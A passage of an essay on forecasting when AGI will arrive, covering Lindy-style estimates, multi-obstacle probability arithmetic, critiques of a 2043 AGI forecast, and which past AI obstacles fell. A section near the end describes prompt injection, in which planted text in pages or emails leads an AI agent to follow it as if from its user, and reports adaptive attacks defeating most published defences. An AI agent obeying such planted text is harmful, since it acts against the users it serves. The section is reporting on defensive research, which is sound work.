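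Marcus's case therefore supports the first premise of the only-delays argument, that there is an obstacle, much better than any particular length of delay. He tied his predictions to the design of the systems rather than to dates, except when he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that there would be no AGI by 2029. By Alexander's rule, Marcus would have the better side of that bet at even odds, because the chance of an advance as large as the transformer within three years is only about 25 percent.

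Someone who thinks AGI needs a replacement for neural networks themselves, which date from the 1950s, should expect a much longer wait, with a median of about seventy years but a 25 percent chance of 23 years or less. Alexander thinks AGI is unlikely to need such a replacement because the human brain is a neural network.

The start date is also open to dispute. One Astral Codex Ten reader didn't see why modern deep learning should be dated from 2010 and proposed a 2015 network design as a better starting point, which would cut the median from sixteen years to eleven. Another pointed out that in 2018 the same method would have predicted a new paradigm in about a year. A third joked that since modern humans had lived without AGI for 300,000 years, they should expect 300,000 more. The method does have a real weakness here, because the formula works equally well with any start date and gives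 no way to choose one. It makes most sense to start from the last comparable success, when people were already searching in roughly the way they do now.

Several readers also objected that Alexander was doing statistics with one data point. His list of landmarks contains more, and there are ways to use them. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, adapt Laplace's rule to events that have already happened several times. A simple alternative is to extend Ord's derivation. If n advances have come in the T years since the first one, each hazard rate k gets a weight of kⁿ × exp(−kT), and the chance that no further advance comes within x years is

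(T/(T + x))ⁿ⁺¹.

This formula reduces to the earlier one when n = 0. The table applies it to Alexander's dates, measuring time from the first advance in each row. The multi-layer perceptron is an early neural network from 1967.

| Advances counted as equal | 25% chance within | Even chance within | 25% chance of more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer only | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning, transformer | 2.5 years | 6.6 years | 16 years |
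| Perceptron, deep learning, transformer | 5.9 years | 15 years | 35 years |
| Deep learning, transformer, human feedback, chain of thought | 1.2 years | 3 years | 6.6 years |

The medians differ by a factor of five, entirely because of what counts as an equal advance. Alexander's claim that the wait could be as short as a few years holds in every row. The chance of a very long wait depends more on this choice, and falls a great deal if the smaller, more recent advances count as the right size. A sceptic has good reason not to count them, because those advances have already happened and the sceptic still thinks something is missing.

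### More researchers, fewer easy ideas

All these figures assume that the hazard rate has stayed constant, but the number of people looking for new ideas has grown enormously. The easiest ideas may already have been found, though, and Alexander thinks the two effects usually cancel, leaving the time between advances about the same. The chip industry's history fits this pattern. For AI, he treats the Lindy estimate as an upper bound, because he thinks the number of researchers has grown unusually fast and AI systems will increasingly contribute.

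The size of the effect depends on how the hazard grows. Ord shows that a version of the Lindy effect still holds if the hazard rises steadily. For example, if it has risen in proportion to the time since the transformer was introduced, the median wait after nine years is 3.7 years, and there is a 25 percent chance of waiting more than nine. If the hazard grows exponentially, the effect disappears. At 20 percent growth a year, the median wait is 3.2 years, and there is a 25 percent chance of waiting more than about seven. Most of the searching since 2017 would then have been recent, and researchers would soon do as much again.

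That growth could also stop. One Astral Codex Ten reader expected a worldwide economic crash if scaling failed, with investment in AI falling to a small fraction of its present level. Another replied that scaling had seemed to stall briefly in 2024 and people had waited to see what happened. But a short stall is poor evidence about a long one. If funding collapsed for years, the Lindy estimate would no longer be an upper bound.

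It is also unclear how hard anyone has been looking for a solution. Alexander argues that the leading laboratories won't risk much on new paradigms while scaling still works, and that if it stops working, they will spend a few months trying proposals they already have. If so, the nine years since the transformer are a poor guide to how long a determined search would take. But a reader objected that smaller laboratories, which can't afford to compete on scale, already have good reason to try the unusual proposals. The more of these they have tried without success, the less likely it is that an existing proposal needs only more money to work.

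### When to drop the rule

Caves imagines a stranger who learns that a woman is celebrating her fiftieth birthday. Gott's rule gives her an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. The stranger should ignore the rule, because everyone knows roughly how long people live.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, explains where Gott's reasoning goes wrong. The reasoning works for a visitor who doesn't know how old the Berlin Wall is and can treat his visit as equally likely to fall at any point in its life. A visitor who knows that the Wall is eight years old should start from his earlier beliefs about how long such walls last and rule out lifetimes shorter than eight years. This produces Gott's formula only if, before learning the age, he thought the probability of a total lifetime T was proportional to 1/T². Ord's spread of unknown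 hazard rates implies the same for long lifetimes. The rule therefore depends on ignorance about the time scale, and Caves recommends it only when nobody can identify one.

In 1999 Caves offered to bet on this. He compiled a notarised list of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked the six that were over ten years old. For each one, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it wouldn't live to twice its current age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying that he didn't bet and that his rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. By 2008 all six dogs had died, so Caves would have won every bet.

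Even a little knowledge changes the forecast. Ord notes that the Lindy effect eventually fades if one can rule out hazard rates close to zero. Suppose someone is sure that, with so many researchers at work, the chance of an advance that matches the transformer is at least 2 percent a year. The chance of waiting more than 27 years drops from 25 to 15 percent. Someone who suspects that no such advance exists would instead put that chance above 25 percent.

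People know much more about a shortage of a resource such as chips than how long it has lasted, so it would be foolish to predict when it will end from its age. Alexander agrees that the best forecast comes from understanding the process, and reserves the rule for cases where people don't understand the process well enough to make one.

An obstacle that seems to require a new idea can turn out not to need one once someone says what is missing. Readers of Astral Codex Ten discussed continual learning, a system's ability to keep learning after its release. One considered it the main bottleneck and doubted that anyone could add it to a model trained by imitation. Another thought the problem was mostly practical and economic, because companies replace their models every few months anyway and have little reason to pay for continual learning. If the second reader is right, the problem's age is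 almost useless as evidence of how long it will last, and it would be better to ask what would make the investment worthwhile.

### How well has the rule predicted?

Gott tested his rule on the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays that were running on the day his paper appeared in 1993. Ord reports that 42 had closed by 2016, all within the 95 percent ranges Gott had given. Of the 313 world leaders in power in 1993, 94 percent left office within their ranges, assuming that none would rule past the age of 100.

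These successes are less impressive than they sound, because the ranges run from one thirty-ninth of the present age to thirty-nine times it. For the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old, the range was about 3 to 4,800 years. As Caves remarks, anyone could have written down a range that wide and been right. A narrower prediction tests the rule better. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won baseball's World Series since 1917, and Gott's rule gave them a 10 percent chance of winning by 2005. According to Caves, treating every major-league team as equally likely to win gave 26 percent. The White Sox won in 2005. One team proves little, but the simple alternative took into account that some team wins nearly every year, which Gott's rule ignores.

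*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* tests single Lindy estimates on the wheeled huts in which swimmers used to change, which were in use from about 1735 to the early 1920s. Doubling the huts' current age gave their total lifespan to within 25 percent during only a quarter of that time. The same would be true of anything, because doubling the age is that accurate only between 37.5 and 62.5 percent of the way through a lifespan, however long it is. The result shows how imprecise a single Lindy estimate must be, but it does not show whether technologies follow the Lindy effect.

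Ord makes a related distinction between calibration and accuracy. Suppose that in every year of each person's life, someone estimated that the person would live for as many more years as they had already lived. Half of the estimates would be too high and half too low, but they would still be very bad, far too low for children and far too high for old people. A method with a good record on average can therefore be badly wrong about a particular case.

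None of these tests involved missing ideas. *Lindy's Law and the Longevity of Scientific Theories* applies the rule to theories, but it argues from philosophy and doesn't count how long theories have lasted. Mathematical conjectures offer better data. *Challenges to the assessment of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* finds that its data fit a constant rate of about 1 percent a year, or an average wait of 100 years, well enough that this simplest model can't be ruled out. If the rate is constant and known, there is no Lindy effect. At 1 percent a year, a nine-year-old conjecture would have a 3 percent chance of being solved within three years, compared with 25 percent by Alexander's method.

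The study warns against reading too much into the fit, because the number of mathematicians has grown so fast that it hides the true pattern. The choice of conjectures also matters. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* notes that people may remember especially hard problems better and may forget old ones that nobody solved. AI also has far more people and money behind it than a typical conjecture, and several quite different ideas might work. A hazard rate as low as 1 percent a year would be surprising for AI, but the comparison shows how much Alexander's figure depends on the assumption that nothing is known about the rate.

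In a cleaner test that is still under way, Sempere (2022) used Laplace's rule in *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* to calculate the chance that mathematicians would settle each of a list of open conjectures by 2027 and by 2032. AI systems have since begun to prove open conjectures, so more may be settled than he predicted. The rule would then have failed because it predicts from a problem's age, which gives no information about a sudden change in who is working on it.

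### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord's own forecast for transformative AI looks much like a Lindy forecast, although he bases it on expert disagreement. *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, gives a median of 2038, twelve years after it was written, and an 80 percent chance that the wait will be between three and 100 years. A Lindy calculation with the same median would give an 80 percent range of about sixteen months to 108 years. The main difference is that Ord gives less weight to the next year or two.

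He has two reasons for such a wide range. The first is that well-informed people disagree, so anyone who picks a narrow range has to assume that many of them are wrong. The second is that many experts are less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is prominent among those who expect powerful AI soon, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. But he gave only a 27 percent chance that it would happen by then, and a 10 percent chance that it would take more than 25 years.

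Ord warns against using this uncertainty to justify choosing a convenient date. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't erupt just because experts also find that credible. And governments can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, since it probably won't until the events arrive. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, he still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away, and he listed carrying on as usual as one of the mistakes people make when they don't know the date.

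He wants governments to do more to prepare for AI arriving early, but thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting slower projects, such as founding a research field or training students. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first.

One reply to the Forethought essay accepts the wide range of dates but still recommends that most people concentrate on the early ones. It gives a 25 percent chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and argues that early arrival would be more dangerous and is easier to plan for, because less will have changed. Work aimed at the early dates should also remain useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates may not be finished in time if AI comes early. This argument is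 good for safety tests that researchers can use on any system, but weaker for plans that depend on the people now running governments and AI companies, since many of them may be gone in fifteen years.

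## What changes when there are several obstacles, or a way round one?

Forecasts based on an obstacle's age, such as Alexander's, assume that only one idea is missing for AGI. Many sceptics think several things are missing, while many of their opponents think there are several routes to AGI, so one blocked route hardly matters. These two views imply very different waits for AGI, even if every obstacle is equally hard.

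### Combining the waits

Suppose three obstacles each have a constant hazard and an even chance of being overcome within five years. The mean wait for each is about 7.2 years, which is longer than five because a few waits are very long. Suppose also, for now, that the obstacles are independent, so progress on one is no evidence about the others.

If AGI requires all three obstacles to fall and people work on them at the same time, it arrives when the last one falls. The chance that all three fall within five years is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. Within ten years each has a 75 percent chance of falling, so the chance that all three fall is 42 percent. The mean wait is about 13 years. While all three stand, the total hazard is three times that of one, so the first falls after 2.4 years on average. The second takes another 3.6 years, and the last takes the full 7.2 years expected for a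 single obstacle.

If researchers have to solve the three problems one after another, the waits add up to a mean of 22 years. But if the three are alternative routes and any one is enough, only the shortest wait matters, and there is an even chance of success within 20 months.

| | All three needed, at the same time | All three needed, in order | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within 5 years | 12.5% | 3% | 87.5% |
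| Within 10 years | 42% | 16% | 98% |
| Within 20 years | 82% | 52% | over 99.9% |
| Mean wait | 13 years | 22 years | 2.4 years |

The mean waits differ by a factor of nine, although the obstacles are the same. Two people can therefore agree about how hard each problem is and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

Years without AGI also affect the forecast differently when there are several obstacles instead of one. If all three must fall and ten years pass without AGI, the chance that it comes in the next five years rises from 12.5 to 43 percent, because one or two of the obstacles have probably fallen by then. Under the Lindy effect, by contrast, ten years without AGI would be a reason to expect a longer wait.

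Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* combines the two effects by modelling AGI as a set of independent requirements of unknown difficulty, which researchers have been working on since 1956. In this model, the yearly chance of AGI starts very low, climbs for decades, and then slowly declines because continued failure makes it more likely that some requirement is very hard.

Adding requirements barely changed Davidson's forecast. In one central version, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.2 percent with a single requirement, 5.4 percent with two and 6.9 percent with a hundred. This is partly because he gave every version the same chance of success in the first hundred years of research. He also assumed only that at least one requirement was still unmet at the end of 2020, so in the version with a hundred, researchers could already have met the other 99. A long list of requirements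 is a reason to expect a long wait only if most of them are still unmet, and he deliberately left that question out.

### Small chances of permanence

More obstacles of this kind only lengthen the delay, unless something else ends the work first. Overcoming ten of them would take a median of about 20 years if people worked on them all at once, and an average of 72 years if people worked on them one at a time. The longer the delay, the more likely it is that something else will end the work. If the chance of that is 1 percent a year, people have a 93 percent chance of overcoming a single obstacle before it happens, and an 81 percent chance of overcoming three one at a time.

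The result changes if each obstacle has even a small chance of never being overcome. If that chance is 10 percent for each of the three, the probability of overcoming them all is at most 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 percent. With ten obstacles, it is at most 35 percent. So someone who answers each of ten objections to AGI with "that will almost certainly be solved", meaning 90 percent, has implied that AGI will probably never arrive.

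Alternative routes have the opposite effect. If any one of the three routes is enough, the chance that all of them stay closed forever is one in a thousand. A workaround, which is a route to the same outcome that leaves the obstacle in place but makes it irrelevant, can therefore greatly strengthen the prediction step.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the obstacles are independent of each other, and that the routes are too. If a single natural limit determined whether all ten obstacles were permanent, the chance that all ten fall would be 90 percent, not 35. The same limit would close all three alternative routes, so having three would be no better than having one.

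### Ten conditions for AGI by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used this kind of multiplication in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an essay contest on the future of AI. They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor, which they put at $25 an hour. They estimated the chance of each of ten conditions, given that the earlier ones had come true.

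| Condition for transformative AGI by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| They invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| They greatly expand the production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
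| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The same paper gives a 41 percent chance of transformative AGI by 2100, about a hundred times its headline figure. Sanders later guessed, "without much thought", that the chance by 2053 was 3 percent. So most of the conditions are delays, and the headline figure is mainly a claim that twenty years is too short to meet them all, not that AGI is practically impossible.

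Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number. Even if each condition had an 80 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all ten would be 11 percent. In defence, they argued that their conditions were general enough to cover every realistic route, and that they had properly estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier conditions had been met.

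The second defence is hard to check, because people are bad at this kind of estimate. Suppose AI has three remaining problems, which are equally likely to be all easy or all hard. Each has a 90 percent chance of being solved by some date if they are easy, and a 10 percent chance if they are hard. Considered alone, each problem has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5 percent. But if the first problem is solved, the problems are probably easy, so the chance for the second rises to 82 percent. If that is solved too, the chance for the third is 89 percent. The correct chance of solving all three is therefore 36.5 percent, nearly three times the 12.5 percent.

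Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and estimated his chance at about 2 percent. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that Silver probably judged the later stages by what he already believed about Trump, not by what he would believe after seeing Trump win the earlier ones. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know to do this find it hard to change their minds enough when they are only imagining the earlier successes. By late March 2016, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, prediction markets gave Trump a 75 percent chance. That implied roughly 80 percent for winning enough delegates and 90 percent for then surviving the convention, which sound overconfident when written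 down one at a time.

The multiplication is sound, and calling it a fallacy doesn't show which of the ten numbers is too low. Sanders says the two of them did allow for early forms of AGI speeding up progress and investment, and that critics are free to think they should have allowed for more. He doubts that human-level AI would bring the rest quickly. He argues that if research needs equal amounts of labour and capital, even a fourfold gain in labour productivity may not matter that much. In a standard economic model with equal shares of labour and capital, that gain would double research output.

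The first defence is weaker. Several conditions can compensate for each other, so AGI doesn't need all of them at the stated level. More efficient algorithms need fewer chips, and a cleverer AI can get more out of clumsy robots. The last five conditions have a different problem, which is that their probabilities depend on how much time is left before 2043 once everything else is ready. A war, for example, would usually slow AI down, and the 70 percent is meant to be the chance that no war pushes transformative AGI past 2043. If everything else were ready by 2033, a war would have to delay AGI by ten years to matter. The list also includes five kinds of bad luck but leaves out good luck, such as an unexpected discovery.

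A long list of possible routes to AGI deserves the same suspicion as a long list of requirements, because it can make success look too likely. Someone who gives each of ten routes a 20 percent chance, and treats them as independent, gets an 89 percent chance that at least one will work. But the routes are rarely independent, because a slump in funding or a shortage of chips would hurt most of them.

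### How the assumptions look in 2026

The lowest number on the list, 16 percent for running costs, now looks the most doubtful. It depends on an estimate that a computer needs about a million calculations to match one firing of a synapse, a connection between brain cells. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. If each fires about once a second, matching the brain takes 10²⁰ calculations a second, which would require thousands of today's best chips. Current models do hours of skilled programming with far less computing power. The paper allowed for algorithms more efficient than the brain, but it seems to have given them too little weight, at least for work on a computer.

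Costs could still matter for the most demanding work, where many copies of a model may run for hours. If a project spent $2,400 on AI in a day, the AI would have to do the work of twelve people to meet the paper's condition, because the same money would pay twelve people $25 an hour for eight hours.

The condition about robots is hard to meet because it requires cheap machines that can do nearly all physical jobs. When the paper appeared, few companies hired people to operate robots remotely, although a human operator would have supplied all the intelligence a robot needed. This suggests that the robots' bodies were a problem as well as their software. The paper's argument about slow learning in the physical world also still partly holds. Sanders pointed out that self-driving cars were taking much longer to learn to drive than teenagers do, because developers had to put cars on the road,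 collect data, retrain the system and redeploy it. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but developing them took well over a decade.

Technology companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres since 2023. The paper's 46 percent for chips and power was already based on the assumption that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than before. The spending supports that assumption, but it doesn't show that the expansion will be large enough. The condition about regulation is probably no more likely to be met than it was in 2023, now that the head of a leading AI company is asking for a slowdown.

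Suppose an optimist raises the first five chances to 90, 80, 60, 90 and 70 percent and leaves the other five alone. The combined chance rises from 0.4 to 10 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that a product of ten guesses is weak evidence, because five changes that don't look extreme can together multiply it by 25.

The definition of transformative AGI matters at least as much as the probability estimates. Sanders agrees that AGI by 2043 is "much, much" more likely than transformative AGI by then. Replacing nearly all human labour requires robots and enormous numbers of chips, but AI could do most research, or become very dangerous, without them. Anyone who cites the paper to show that AI risk is remote therefore has to explain why AI would not become dangerous before cheap robots are available.

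### Would progress resume after a stall?

Alexander's second claim in his Astral Codex Ten post doesn't depend on the Lindy estimate. He expects that if progress stalls, one of the proposals the laboratories try will work within a few months, and progress will then continue from where it stopped, at the same rate. If he is right, extrapolating from LLMs gives roughly the correct date for AGI even if LLMs can never become AGI.

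This sounds most plausible if one thing is missing, and many sceptics name several. Davidson gives good exploration, planning at several levels, memory and learning from few examples as a possible list of requirements. A typical sceptic's list has six problems:

- planning tasks that contain smaller tasks
- continual learning
- learning from video
- learning from little data
- generalising to unfamiliar situations
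- reliability

Suppose the laboratories are as good as Alexander hopes and have an even chance of solving each of the six problems within six months. If they work on all six at once, the median wait is 19 months. If they have to solve them in order, the mean is more than four years. "A few months" is then too optimistic, but not by enough to reassure anyone who worries about AGI. If each problem has an even chance of taking more than five years, the same calculations give a median of 16 years and a mean of 43. The number of problems matters, but their difficulty matters more, and listing the problems doesn't show how difficult they are.

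Such lists probably also overstate the number of obstacles. A system that generalised better would need less data and make fewer mistakes, so a single advance might remove three of the six, which would then be closer to one obstacle. But the solutions have to work together, and a good method for continual learning might not combine with a good method for planning.

Some of the problems may also have workarounds. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from 971,000 human games and then practised against itself for, by one estimate, the equivalent of 60,000 years. Sceptics rightly cite this as proof that AI learns inefficiently, but AlphaStar still reached the game's top rank, because computers can simulate huge numbers of games quickly. The same workaround wouldn't produce a good AI swimming teacher, since nobody can simulate millions of children learning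 to swim.

It can also be hard to tell how much of a problem remains. Sceptics have illustrated poor generalisation with MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned 57 Atari games but couldn't play a 58th. Optimists reply that, year after year, models master the tests designed to expose such gaps. Sceptics answer that LLMs quickly master any test whose answers are easy to check, and that researchers seldom test abilities that are hard to check. Both sides may be right, in which case high scores show that models have improved but not that the problem is solved.

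AI may also shorten the search for the next paradigm. If LLMs stopped improving, existing models could still write code and help with experiments, so laboratories would have more help than they had in finding the last one.

The weakest part of Alexander's claim is that progress would resume at the same rate. In earlier paradigm shifts, chips kept getting better whatever happened in AI, because people bought them for games and ordinary computing. Today much of the growth in computing power comes from spending on AI, which investors fund because they expect AI to keep improving. A stall of a few months would probably do little harm, and if companies kept installing chips in the meantime, progress might even jump when a new method arrived. After a stall of several years, with the funding gone, developers could run a new method in idle data centres but would have to win back investors to build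 more.

Sanders expects the yearly chance of transformative AGI to rise for a while and then fall, because a long wait would suggest that some ingredient is missing and hard to find. A short stall fits both his view and Alexander's. If the laboratories tried most existing proposals at full scale and none worked, that would be good evidence for Sanders's view.

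## Which obstacles to AI fell, and which have lasted?

Enough time has passed to compare what people said about several obstacles to AI with what happened. Researchers solved some and found workarounds for others. They overcame a few by keeping the same basic method and using far more money, data or computing power. Some remain, including one that researchers have been trying to overcome for thirteen years.

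### The limits of simple neural networks

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the simplest neural networks. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. The standard example of a function it can't compute is "exclusive or", which is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on and no otherwise. Each weight must exceed the threshold, because either input alone should produce a yes. The threshold can't be negative, because the output should be no when both inputs are off. But then the sum of the two weights also exceeds the threshold, so the perceptron wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on.

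Minsky and Papert knew that a network with an extra layer can compute "exclusive or", but nobody had a good way to train one, and they suspected that adding layers would prove "sterile". Interest in neural networks fell sharply. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks with several layers could be trained by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to find how much each weight contributed to it. Paul Werbos had described the essential method in his doctoral thesis in 1974, about five years after Minsky and Papert's book, but it took another twelve years to catch on.

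The proof that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute "exclusive or" is still correct, and neural networks work around this limit by adding layers. A sceptic who concluded in 1969 that neural networks had no future was therefore wrong, even though the proof was right.

### The supply of training text

In October 2022 researchers at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, forecast that developers would probably run out of high-quality text to train on before 2026. In 2024 they moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, partly because developers had learned to train on the same text several times and to make better use of ordinary web pages. That December Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a machine learning conference that there was only one internet and that the usual way of training models on ever more text would end.

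The first deadline has passed and models are still improving quickly. Developers now get much of the improvement by having a model attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. They also train on text that other models wrote. The supply of human writing is as finite as Epoch said, but that limit matters less than it did. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander remarks that researchers keep inventing ways past data shortages, and that nobody knows how long they can continue. The substitutes work better in some subjects than others, since a computer can check a proof or a program far more easily than legal advice.

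### METR's task-length curve

The evaluation group METR compares AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the method, which uses 228 software tasks. A task's length is the time a professional engineer needs for it, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. On METR's graph, time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019.

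In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that the data support an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. The S-curve they fitted was steepest on 6 June 2025, about eight months before they published. Its mean squared error on 15 leading models was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they chose the curve to minimise that error, while METR's method minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Squared errors in the horizon itself depend mostly on the few latest models, so the comparison favoured the S-curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that it wasn't fair.

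They also gave a reason to expect a plateau. In their second model, a system's capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for training it to reason. When one technology levels off, another still in its steep phase can keep the total growing, so growth looks exponential as long as new technologies keep arriving. They estimated that base models passed their steepest point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. Without another breakthrough of that size, progress would then flatten. They presented this as a plausible alternative and said it was not a rigorous forecast.

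The simple S-curve failed almost at once because the next model landed above it, as Alexander pointed out. The two-part model is harder to judge because its projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026. By then, METR's measure was reaching its limit. According to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), METR's rule for fitting the trend leaves out models with a time horizon of more than 16 hours, so the graph can no longer show much about whether progress in the strongest models has slowed.

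Growth had already sped up before that point. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's doubling time as 196 days over 2019 to 2025 but 131 days since 2023, which correspond to 3.6-fold and 6.9-fold growth a year. The same paper uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46 percent of the growth in time horizons and extra computing power for the rest. On that estimate, developers overcame slightly more than half of this obstacle by spending more on computing and the rest by improving algorithms.

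Even people who expected fast progress underestimated it. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's mid-January forecast of time horizons for all of 2026 already looked clearly too low by early March.

### Puzzles designed to be hard for AI

The ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet began in 2019, consist of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids, works out the rule that changes one into another, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each task in the second version was solved by at least two members of the public with no training.

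OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 percent on that version, ARC-AGI-2, in May 2025. That December, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported that the best commercial model scored 37.6 percent. By July 2026 the best score was 92.5 percent, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The obstacle lasted eighteen months after o3's score.

The third version, introduced in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games. Players get no instructions and have to discover the goal and the rules by acting (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). People could solve every game. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, every leading model scored below 1 percent, which the test's creators took as a sign of how far AI remained from human adaptability. A model got nearly everything right a little over five months later.

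How close AI models are to solving ARC-AGI-3 depends on the test setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups. In the Standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. In the Provider Adapter setup, the system also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. In September, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 percent in the Standard setup and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter setup. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent and 100 percent, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

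Over the summer, OpenAI had already disputed which score counts, saying that ARC Prize's setup understated what an earlier model could do. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet answered that general settings available to every customer are fair, but that nobody may use a setup built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. That seems the right rule for finding out what AI can do in practice. It also means that a large part of what looked like a missing ability to adapt was a problem of memory between moves. Even at its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent with the Provider Adapter, compared with 35.2 percent in the Standard setup.

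ARC Prize had also expected one difference to last: even when an AI solved a game, it might need many more moves than a person. But in the Provider Adapter setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize considers this a major milestone but not AGI, because the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

Only some developers have overcome the obstacle so far. In ARC Prize's list of ARC-AGI-3 scores, the best from any company other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is 10 percent, for xAI's Grok 4.7 in September. Several models that score lower than that on ARC-AGI-3 do well on ARC-AGI-2.

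### Inputs that mislead a model

In December 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make an image classifier give the wrong answer by changing a picture so slightly that people saw no difference. Researchers have kept proposing defences since then, and others have kept breaking them. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten methods for detecting such images. In 2018 they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences from a leading conference, found that seven depended on the same weakness, and overcame six of those completely and the other partly. In 2020 a team that included Carlini broke thirteen more defences. The inventors had tried to test these against attacks adapted to each defence, but their tests were incomplete.

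Defenses against altered images have improved, but slowly. On a standard test with small photographs, the best-defended networks classified about 46 percent of altered images correctly in 2017 and about 74 percent in 2024. Undefended networks classify more than 99 percent of the unaltered images correctly.

The problem has since spread to language models. In September 2022 the programmer Simon Willison coined the name "prompt injection" for attacks in which someone plants text that an AI system reads and then follows as if it came from its user. The text may be in a web page, an email or a document. The problem is much more serious for AI agents, because they read such text and can then act on it. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attackers got through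 most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero for attacks. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

Developers can partly work around the weakness by restricting what an agent can do without asking. This limits the damage from a successful attack but doesn't remove the weakness.

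By the Lindy rule, a problem that has lasted thirteen years has a one-in-four chance of ending within about four more. Treating prompt injection as a new problem that began in 2022 would shorten the four years to seventeen months. The longer estimate is more sensible, because defences against prompt injection have failed in the same way as defences against the older attack.

### Invented facts

Language models sometimes produce false claims that no source supports, such as accounts of court cases that never happened. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, predicted that developers would largely eliminate such errors by 2025. The same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected the problem to be much less severe within a year and a half to two years.

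Altman's vaguer forecast has proved more accurate. Newer models make up false information less often, especially when they can search the web, but they still do it. In September 2025 OpenAI published figures for two of its models on a test of short factual questions. Both got about the same number right, but the older model answered almost every question and was wrong on 75 percent of them, while the newer one declined to answer about half and was wrong on 26 percent.

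The accompanying paper attributes part of the problem to how developers score their models. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model that is 10 percent sure of an answer averages 0.1 points by guessing and gets none by answering "I don't know", so it should always guess. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50 percent sure. Developers could change the scoring, so this part of the obstacle persists because they haven't chosen to remove it. But the model's confidence must also be accurate, and for an open question such as a request for a biography, there may be no easy way to check the answer.

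### Driverless cars and radiologists

In September 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. Eight years later, in October 2020, Google's car project, now called Waymo, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in part of the Phoenix area. Other forecasts missed by more. In April 2019, for example, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

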